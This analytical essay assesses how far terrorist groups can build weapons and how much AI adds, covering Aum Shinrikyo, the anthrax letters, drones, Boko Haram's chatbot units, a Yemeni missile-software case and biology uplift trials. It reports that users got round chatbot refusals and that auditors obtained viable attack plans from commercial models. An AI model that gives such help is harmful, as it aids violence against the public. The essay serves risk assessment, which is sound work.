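*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account, drawing on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, emphasises practical skill most. He said at the report's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied viruses, but both of the biological weapons the cult chose depended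 on bacteria. The chemists also found it easier to buy what they needed, at a time when the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons had not yet taken effect.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, looked for causes of the program's failure inside the cult. He accepted that the scientific hurdles were high, but thought that sound scientific judgement was difficult in a paranoid, violent group given to fantasy. On his account, cults may be the organisations least suited to this kind of work.

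The later interviews support him. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara, according to Global Security Newswire. Few members would have wanted to report a failure in a group that had killed a man for trying to leave. The cult tested its supposed toxin on mice, saw no effect and sprayed it anyway. Eden and colleagues note that scientists in Iraq and Libya, who feared Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Gaddafi, also gave them unrealistic reports on their nuclear programmes.

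Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, thinks any one of several problems would have been enough to make Aum fail. The most likely single explanation is that Aum never possessed a dangerous organism. If it had, he expects members would have struggled to grow it, almost certainly exposed themselves to it, and spread it too poorly to harm many others.

The cult's chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, secrecy and habit of flattery, but only the chemical programme produced a weapon that killed. Bad management therefore cannot explain the difference, which suggests that the causes were skill and the greater difficulty of working with living organisms. Management may still explain why a cult with so much money never recruited someone with the right skills, or never noticed that it needed to.

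### The argument from past failure

Many sceptics about terrorism with weapons of mass destruction rely on Aum's failure. Their argument has three premises.

1. Aum had more money, more scientists and more will to kill than almost any other violent group.
2. It failed to make a biological weapon that worked.
3. Whatever caused the failure would hold back other groups too.

They conclude from these that other groups will probably fail. Bergen (2026), a historian of the campaign against al-Qaeda, calls the case instructive and suggests that officials who had known it better might have doubted al-Qaeda's ability to mount a large attack of this kind. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) are similarly sceptical in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, where they complain that nightmare scenarios now distort policy on unconventional weapons.

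The researchers Marshall and Juelich criticised the argument in the online journal War on the Rocks on 20 November 2026. Vladimir Ovchinsky (2026) summarises their article in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism"). Marshall and Juelich dispute the first premise by questioning what kind of expertise Aum had. Endo had a degree in veterinary medicine and an unfinished doctorate on viruses, and he gave important tasks to people with no training in biology. So a group can employ scientists and still have nobody who knows how to build a weapon.

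Marshall and Juelich mainly dispute the third premise. In Aum Shinrikyo, secrecy kept knowledge from the people who needed it, senior members made technical decisions they did not understand, and rivalry encouraged leaders to use weapons that nobody had properly tested. When a commercial sprayer would have taken two months to arrive, Asahara told his followers to build one themselves, and it kept breaking down. A better-run group could avoid these mistakes. Marshall and Juelich add that AI may now make up for both missing expertise and poor organisation.

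Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves in ways that make learning harder, because they must avoid detection. A group in hiding cannot advertise for specialists, consult outsiders freely or let its teams compare notes. She found the same obstacles in Aum and in South Africa's small state programme as in large state programmes. Al-Qaeda also kept its two anthrax projects apart to avoid detection.

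The reply explains only some of Aum's mistakes. Any clandestine group has to limit who knows what, and a police visit can frighten it into destroying months of work. But Asahara could have kept the project secret without ignoring a failed test or refusing a two-month wait. A patient leader who rewarded honest reports could avoid both errors. The third premise is therefore partly true, and a future group could do better than Aum without being exceptionally talented.

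How much a group gains from overcoming one obstacle depends on how many others remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five stages and a group has an even chance of getting through each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. A tool that guaranteed success at one stage would raise this to only about 6 per cent. Better management or training that increased the chance at every stage to 80 per cent would raise it to about 33 per cent. This arithmetic supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection to threat assessments that look at a single stage. It also suggests that a general improvement in competence would be more worrying than a breakthrough at one stage.

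Some biologists think the skill barrier is lower than she suggests. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on attackers' inexperience is a weak security strategy. By contrast, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* counts the idea that biology is becoming easy for outsiders among a set of "myths". The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of project, and those with many stages need a wider range of skills.

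The number of trained biologists complicates both positions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. A lack of basic skill cannot explain why these graduates don't attack. Most of them have no wish to hurt anyone, so we can't infer from their behavior how many untrained people would attack if they could.

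### The anthrax letters of 2001

Anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and members of Congress in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax for many years at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

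If the FBI was right, Ivins did alone what Aum's biological programme could not. He already had the skill, and his employer had provided the organism for lawful vaccine research. The case fits the claim that practical skill matters most, but it fits less well with the claim that teamwork is indispensable, at least for an attack on this scale. Ivins had, however, learned his trade in a large institution and drew on his colleagues' knowledge.

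An insider also avoids most of the difficulties of working in secret. Handling anthrax was part of Ivins's job, so he did not have to hide a laboratory or explain unusual purchases. Export controls and police raids offer little protection against such a person. Employers can do more by checking who has access to dangerous organisms, recording what those people use and taking colleagues' worries seriously.

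The sender killed few people for someone with so much expertise, but it is hard to infer from this how many he could have killed, because nobody knows whether he wanted to kill more. Some of the letters contained a warning to take penicillin, which suggests that he may not have.

### Islamic State's chemical weapons

Unlike Aum and al-Qaeda, Islamic State openly governed territory. It captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014 and held it for three years, which gave it access to the university's laboratories and local industry. Its recruits included an engineer who had worked on chemical weapons for Saddam Hussein's government. A coalition air strike killed him in January 2015.

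Besides chlorine, the group used its weak mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the group responsible for mustard attacks on the Syrian towns of Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016. The group's chemical weapons killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs.

Territory removed some of the obstacles Aum had faced. Islamic State could use its laboratories without hiding them from the local police, and it could test its weapons by firing them at enemy troops. But its enemies could also bomb the city it held. Twenty years earlier, Aum had made sarin, a deadlier agent than Islamic State's mustard, without holding any territory. This suggests that trained chemists matter more than land, though the two groups also had different aims. Islamic State was fighting a war in which ordinary explosives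 worked well, so it had less reason than a doomsday cult to perfect a chemical weapon.

### How far a few cases can be trusted

Aum's sarin attacks show that a private group can make a nerve agent and kill with it. Its failure with anthrax is only weak evidence that private groups cannot make a biological weapon. If groups with Aum's resources succeeded half the time, the first to try would still fail half the time, and the first three would all fail one time in eight.

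Aum's many attempts were not independent of each other. The same people made the same kinds of mistake under the same leader, so after the first failure a second was likely. Bleek counts only two known efforts by non-state actors to make anthrax or other biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum's programme, which harmed nobody, and the 2001 letters, which killed five people. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

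The record is probably also incomplete. Neither the victims nor the police realised in 1993 that Aum had attacked anyone with anthrax, and this came to light only because a later attack succeeded. Other groups may also have failed without anyone noticing. If so, the known cases make success look more common than it is, which supports the sceptics.

Studies of how programmes failed are more informative than a count of failures. A lack of practical skill held back both the Stepnogorsk factory and Aum, though they had almost nothing else in common. That is good reason to expect the same difficulty elsewhere, as long as people have to learn the skill slowly from others. Bleek also warns that groups can persist. Aum kept going despite repeated failures and moved on to sarin when its work on biological weapons did not succeed. Its first attacks harmed nobody, and the police missed the chance to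 stop the later ones.

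## How armed groups adopt technology that anyone can buy

Aum Shinrikyo tried to make its own weapons, but most armed groups adopt technology instead. They take a product that someone else developed, adapt it where necessary and bring it into regular use. Adoption differs from invention, which means creating a new product or method, and involves more than acquisition. A group that has received a drone has not adopted drones until it also has pilots, spare batteries and a routine for using them.

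Terrorist groups seldom invent anything, for reasons that Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute. Groups have to consider the consequences of failure, and testing a new bomb gives the authorities more chances to notice. Familiar methods also work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

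Armed groups usually innovate by combining things that already exist. The hijackers of September 2001 combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. In 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. Byman and Subrahmanian find that groups tend to wait until a technology is on sale, in wide use, or proven by governments and companies. By then ordinary customers have found most of the faults and the price has usually come down.

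### Affordance

An affordance is something that an object or place allows a particular user to do. The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the idea to describe how animals use their surroundings. A tree can offer food, a lookout or an escape from a predator, depending on the animal. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) applies the idea to terrorism. It distinguishes a tool's features, which belong to the tool, from its affordances, which also depend on who is using it and what they know.

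The Provisional IRA's use of parking timers in bombs shows the difference between a product's features and its uses. Every buyer got the same features, including a mechanical clock that ran for up to 60 minutes, but only a bomb-maker could use the timer to delay an explosion, which its inventors presumably never imagined.

In design, a hidden affordance is a use of a tool that is hard to see. A false affordance is a use that a tool seems to offer but does not, because the user has misunderstood the tool or because the tool works badly. For example, a chatbot has a false affordance when it gives a confident but wrong answer about a weapon, and the user may discover the error only when acting on the answer.

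### How drones reach armed groups

In 2022 and 2023 the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, asked governments how armed groups get and use drones. Their *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) identifies six main ways these groups get drones, including commercial purchase, illicit trafficking and illicit manufacture. The groups rely mainly on commercial sources. Many still cannot get advanced military drones, but some are trying to set up workshops to modify and improve the drones they have.

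In February 2017 the organisation's field investigators documented a commercial quadcopter that a group had converted to drop a bomb. The following year they examined the remains of a drone that combined commercial components with a locally made airframe. A group that can build its own airframes does not need to buy complete drones, but it still needs a supplier for the components.

The governments described twelve ways groups use drones, most prominently for surveillance and reconnaissance. Few had seen a group arm a drone, though several had noticed attempts. The findings are a better guide to the range of uses than to how common each one is. UNOCT sent its questionnaire to every UN member state, but only 21 supplied the answers behind its figures on acquisition and weaponisation.

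In some places armed drones were already routine. Published counts put drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels at 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The number roughly doubled in 2022 and would have done so again in 2023 if the early pace had continued. The counts do not show how many attacks hurt anyone. Some of the early increase may reflect better recording, because soldiers and police start to report a kind of attack separately once they expect it, but the overall rise is hard to explain unless the cartels rapidly changed how they fight.

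A survey of what each government has seen can miss such an increase in attacks, because it counts a country with hundreds of attacks the same as a country with one. The cartels had money but no foreign government arming them, which suggests that a group can go from a handful of drone attacks to several a week without state support.

State patrons matter more for equipment that groups cannot buy in shops. A UN panel of experts reported in 2018 that the Houthi movement in Yemen had military drones of Iranian origin. CSIS notes that Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran backs, has combined drones with precision-guided munitions and information operations. A patron can also train operators and replace losses. But most patrons limit their help because they want to be able to deny involvement and avoid a direct fight with a stronger enemy. They may also worry about what their clients will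 learn to do. Byman and Subrahmanian expect such worries to restrain Iran if it helps its proxies with AI, and think that help would go mainly into propaganda, cyber disruption and targeted support.

People also carry skills with them when they leave war zones. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether more wars outside the great powers would raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Of the three pathways they examine, they consider the transfer of capability out of war zones the most closely tied to such wars. The other two, AI help with planning and with coordination, depend mainly on progress in AI, but war makes both more dangerous by producing more radicalised people with operational experience.

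UNOCT found that some armed groups were already sharing what they knew about drones with others. Border officials can seize a drone but not a returning fighter's skill at flying one. A few experienced pilots could save a new group months of trial and error by teaching its members to fly. Aum's biologists lacked this kind of hands-on teaching, although flying a commercial drone is far easier to learn than growing a pathogen.

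### Boko Haram's AI units

Commercial AI is the newest technology that armed groups have adopted. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published the most detailed study of this in July 2026, on Boko Haram. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement that emerged in Nigeria in the early 2000s, and its insurgency has killed about 43,000 people. The study covers its two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

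Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She had studied the group for almost a decade but still had to build a great deal of trust before people would talk, she explains in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, ADF Magazine reports.

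They said both factions had set up dedicated AI units behind the front line. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, from an association of security professionals, says these teams had five to twenty people. The units put questions to commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and turned the answers into advice for commanders. They also managed the accounts and paid for subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up the chain of command.

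This arrangement gives the leaders control and keeps the group from losing its knowledge of AI when one member dies or defects. Unlike Aum's secrecy, it still lets answers reach the fighters who asked.

Much of the training came from abroad. Former ISWAP members described foreign operatives who visited camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders, bringing laptops and offering help afterwards. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. Former members of JAS said they had learned from different jihadist contacts. Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI is spreading through the same routes as weapons skills and drone knowledge did earlier. She also considers it likely that similar training has reached other branches of the Islamic State. She interviewed former members of only one movement, so she infers this from how the organisation usually shares techniques.

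Interviewees said members mostly used AI for practical tasks: identifying captured military equipment, finding faults in weapons, improving explosive devices, and helping with logistics and secrecy. Members consulted it before and during attacks, and afterwards asked it what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had once lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an operation. With AI's help, he said, it learned that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. Some interviewees also said AI had helped them improve the armed drones they built.

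The chatbots refused some requests, but former members said that trained users could often get round these refusals and regarded them as an inconvenience. Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group used AI for conventional fighting.

Trenches around a Nigerian military base stopped an ISWAP assault by motorcycle. Commanders reportedly asked a chatbot how riders could jump across. Fighters then practised the jump; 18 died in training and eight mastered it. In a later assault, riders got over the trenches. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) provisionally identifies this assault with an attack on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, because a Nigerian news report, which does not mention AI, describes motorcycles crossing trenches there. If the identification is right, the attackers still lost, since the state's governor afterwards congratulated the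 army on decisively defeating them.

More than two men died for each one who learned the manoeuvre. The chatbot could describe a jump, but riders still had to learn it by practising. Few organisations would accept such losses to acquire a skill. The deaths reflect how little the commanders valued their fighters' lives as much as the quality of the advice.

### What the interviews can and cannot establish

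The evidence for all this comes mainly from former members' memories. People who worked with a prestigious new tool may exaggerate its importance, and some may have repeated what their commanders told them. Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to notice contradictions. But she did not measure how much AI improved the group's performance, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

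Judging what AI added requires knowing how the same group would have fought without it. The foreign trainers make this especially hard. If smaller, better-coordinated attacks followed their visits, the cause might have been the chatbots, the trainers' own experience or lessons the group had learned from losing members. ASIS treats the findings as evidence of uplift, the difference a tool makes to what its user can do. The interviews make uplift plausible, but they cannot show how large it was.

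The interviews are better evidence that the groups adopted chatbots than that chatbots helped them. An interviewee could misjudge whether a chatbot improved a bomb and still accurately describe his unit's laptops, paid accounts and the person assigned to question the chatbot. Several people from rival factions described similar arrangements, which would be unlikely if the units did not exist.

Most of the reported use dates from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, but newer tests give some reason to doubt this. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a finding by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office's investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to the finding, which was published on 18 November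 2026. This shows that the systems can still give such help, but not that Boko Haram still gets it.

### Weapons software in Yemen

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, reported a case from Yemen based on its own records. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of engineers in the north of the country who used Claude to develop software for steering weapons. The engineers were working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design.

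The engineers used Claude in place of human programmers, running several copies at once and dividing the work among them. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, because within hours the engineers were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had produced a working weapon for use in the field. It banned every account it could link to them, but by then they had built simulation tools that they could run without Claude.

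Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the work. Location alone does not prove that the Houthis ran the programme, and even if they did, it would be unclear whether this counts as a non-state case, because their status is disputed.

Unlike Boko Haram's commanders, the engineers already had expertise and hardware, and the model replaced colleagues they would otherwise have had to recruit. That could matter a great deal to a small programme in a poor country, where people who can write such software are scarce and a foreign specialist may be hard to hire secretly. Anthropic could see the requests and the software but had limited knowledge of the wider programme. It cannot tell from its records how far the engineers would have got with free software and more time.

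### Is adoption fast or slow?

Before Juelich's study, several researchers had concluded that terrorists were adopting AI slowly. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, found only scattered experiments, mostly in propaganda. The Afghan branch of the Islamic State had used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but the technique did not become standard. Between January and May 2025, AI-generated material appeared in only about 2 per cent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities. Wells also knew of a few cases linked to violence, such as a school stabbing in Finland by a 16-year-old who had used AI to prepare. In these cases, AI did not appear to provide any help that would have been hard to find elsewhere.

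Wells tested possible explanations for the slower adoption of AI by terrorists by comparing terrorists with organised criminals, who had quickly taken it up for fraud, fake identity documents and hacking. If the tools were too hard to use, criminals should have struggled too. Old, hierarchical crime groups had also adopted AI, so age and hierarchy alone do not seem to prevent adoption. The remaining explanations are ideology, which constrains terrorists more than criminals, and lack of need. Wells suggests that groups in the regions with the most terrorism may be doing well enough with their existing methods.

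Glazzard and colleagues are similarly sceptical. They accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but see little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities. They doubt that jihadists, who prize religious authority, would accept an algorithm as a spokesman for their cause. They also point out that many people in the worst-affected countries are offline. Internet access in Chad was 13 per cent in 2025. They cite an unpublished 2026 paper by the scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who argues that jihadists appear not to be using generative AI because they have no operational need for it.

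Juelich's interviews contradict most of these explanations for at least one group, Boko Haram. Trenches and broken weapons gave its commanders practical reasons to ask AI for help. Religion did not stop them. One former commander said, "God has helped us, and so will AI." A movement may distrust sermons written by AI and still take its advice on engine repair. Poor internet access in the region also matters less when a small unit asks questions for everyone and foreign contacts help with equipment and accounts.

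Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers looked. In June 2025 the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) described African terrorist groups' use of AI as unsophisticated, citing an article which found that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. Juelich's interviewees described a far wider range of uses by the same faction, many of them in 2024. The two accounts overlap in time, so a sudden change in the group's behaviour cannot explain the difference.

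Groups publish propaganda for people to see, but when a member asks an AI model about a faulty rifle, the question leaves traces only on the user's device and the company's servers. Researchers who study online material would therefore find mostly propaganda even if a group also used AI every day to plan attacks. Few had looked for other uses of AI. Glazzard and colleagues cite a review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which considered, in passing, how better access to information might help terrorists. Small Wars Journal (2025) also criticised researchers for concentrating on propaganda and neglecting operational planning.

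Interviews can reveal private use, but they can also overstate how common it is, because researchers learn most from people who have something to describe. Boko Haram also has unusual advantages, including a record of adapting quickly and close ties to the Islamic State. Wells was describing terrorists in general, including far-right activists and people acting alone. His account could be roughly right for most of them and still be badly wrong about ISWAP. No one has interviewed enough former members of other groups to say which case is typical.

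The two sides also disagree more about how far AI has spread than about its effects. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the impact to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less skilled attackers becoming modestly more competent. Juelich describes more extensive use, but nearly all of it improves things the group already did. A group can consult chatbots every day and change little beyond making somewhat better repairs and wasting fewer men. Even small improvements can lead to many deaths when a group carries out attacks regularly.

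Clara Broekaert and a colleague, Webber, found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Wells had already expected investigators to find more such cases simply because more people of every kind were using chatbots. He warned that it would be hard to tell real innovation from ordinary habit. An attacker who asks a chatbot about train times, for example, has done little more than earlier attackers did with a search engine.

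AI companies can see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies hold secret reports, and researchers hear from former fighters, but nobody puts this evidence together. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), the security expert Rebecca Hersman proposes combining it through a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share such information securely. The Yemen case suggests that company records could add a lot, since the engineers had no reason to advertise their work online. Those records would still miss groups that run open-weight models on their own computers, so investigators would have to learn about these groups from captured machines and former members.

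## How much AI adds to what a group could already do

The Boko Haram interviews could not measure uplift, because that requires comparing results with and without the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that AI researchers usually use "uplift" to mean a change in human performance "attributable to AI access". The paper avoids using the word as a label for studies, because it leaves out how the researchers ran the study, what exactly they measured and whether performance rose or fell.

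Subtracting one result from the other can give a very different impression from dividing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool raises one group's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent and another's from 40 to 60 per cent. The first group's chance triples, while the second's grows by half. But over 100 attempts by each group, the tool would add about two successes for the first and twenty for the second.

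The size of the uplift also depends on what people can use without the AI tool. Most researchers give the comparison group the internet, because a real attacker would have it too. Uplift would look larger if that group had only textbooks, and smaller if it had an expert's help.

### Knowledge, refusals and use

A model can score well on knowledge tests and still add little to what a group could already do. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a later model scored higher on three of four knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had tested before. Specialists write the questions in tests like these, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong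 answer.

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declines all of them gives a group no uplift, whatever its capabilities. Even a refusal rate of zero doesn't show that a model gives uplift, because its answers may be wrong or easy to find elsewhere.

Evidence of use, such as Boko Haram's paid accounts, does not measure uplift either.

### Helping beginners and helping experts

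AI could make a beginner competent at something many people can already do, or it could help an expert do something new. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, sets a separate threshold for each. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

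In the formula for expected harm, AI help for beginners mainly affects how many people try and how often they succeed. AI help for experts could also raise the severity of an attack, since a new weapon might get past existing vaccines or detectors.

Many users fall between these two cases. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They expect lone actors to gain information but remain limited by their practical skill, while an organised group can pool skills to use the same information. States may gain proportionally less because they start from a high level, but a small improvement to a large programme could still matter more in absolute terms.

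### Tests on paper and on computers

Early concern came from a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. Chan and colleagues summarise two controlled studies that followed. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating biological threats and compared those who had its GPT-4 model with those who had only the internet. GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. In a RAND exercise, teams playing attackers wrote plans with or without a chatbot, and judges found no significant difference in the plans' viability. Both studies are now of historical interest, because developers have replaced the models several times since.

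*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. In the study, 57 novices were given difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked in only one of these two conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The AI users had several models from mid-2025 and could check one against another.

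Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. They describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a virology problem for which the researchers gave every participant the key paper. Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the advantage, which suggests that AI had been helping people find the right source as much as understand it.

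Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. This may overstate how well the novices did against experts, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so many participants were probably rejecting correct answers or asking the models poor questions.

### Novices in a laboratory

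The largest trial of physical work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

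Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teaching, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

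The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete them.

The AI group did better on other measures. In that group, 69 per cent learned to keep human cells growing, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap was larger, and significant, among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the success rate, to 2.62.

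The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows how to hold and move things. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think the models helped less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The results only partly support the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Specialists had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Nearly everyone failed the later tasks.

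Chan and colleagues conclude from this research that AI provides real uplift, but mainly in digital work, which is the best reading of the evidence so far. They also warn against comparing effect sizes across studies, because scoring a written answer is very different from scoring a living cell culture.

### Why one year's result does not settle the next

The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

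Forecasters also overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group.

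The models have changed too. Participants did most of their work before OpenAI released GPT-5, two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, half a year later, and Anthropic released several stronger models in the months that followed. Users are also becoming more experienced. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

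New equipment could add more to a group's abilities than better answers from AI models. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Such a robot replaces some of the manual skill that novices lack, though a group would still have to obtain it and keep it running.

None of this shows that today's models would produce a different result. The models of mid-2025 already had excellent scores on biology tests, but those scores did not carry over to the laboratory, and higher scores since then may not either. The only way to find out is to repeat the experiment. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial about every six months and identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of skilled staff rather than a shortage of money.

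### What developers' own tests show

Developers can test a model before releasing it to the public, sometimes with experts. Anthropic's results from 2026 show uneven progress. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which participants wrote a virology protocol. Those who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for users of Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for users of Opus 4.5, both earlier models. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Users of Opus 4.6 made more errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly chance.

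In June Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model fell short of CB-2. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution, because it finds it hard to determine with confidence whether the model has done so.

Specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model gave information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given any of the company's models a 4, the score for a world-leading expert.

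In a separate exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the other teams'. This is some evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise. However, no team worked without the AI model for comparison. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without it, but people are poor judges of what they would have done without help.

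The model's answers also understated real obstacles until users challenged the model, and some of its figures were guesses. Experts tended to catch these errors, while less experienced users included them in their plans. A confident but unreliable assistant may therefore help experts more than the beginners whom many people worry about.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Anthropic's results for the next version, released in November. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what score would have reached that threshold. His complaint is persuasive because Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides whether its own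 product has reached it. He also doubts that this method will detect a sudden jump in advance.

OpenAI uses a similar scale. It rated its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capability but below "Critical".

### The covert test of public chatbots

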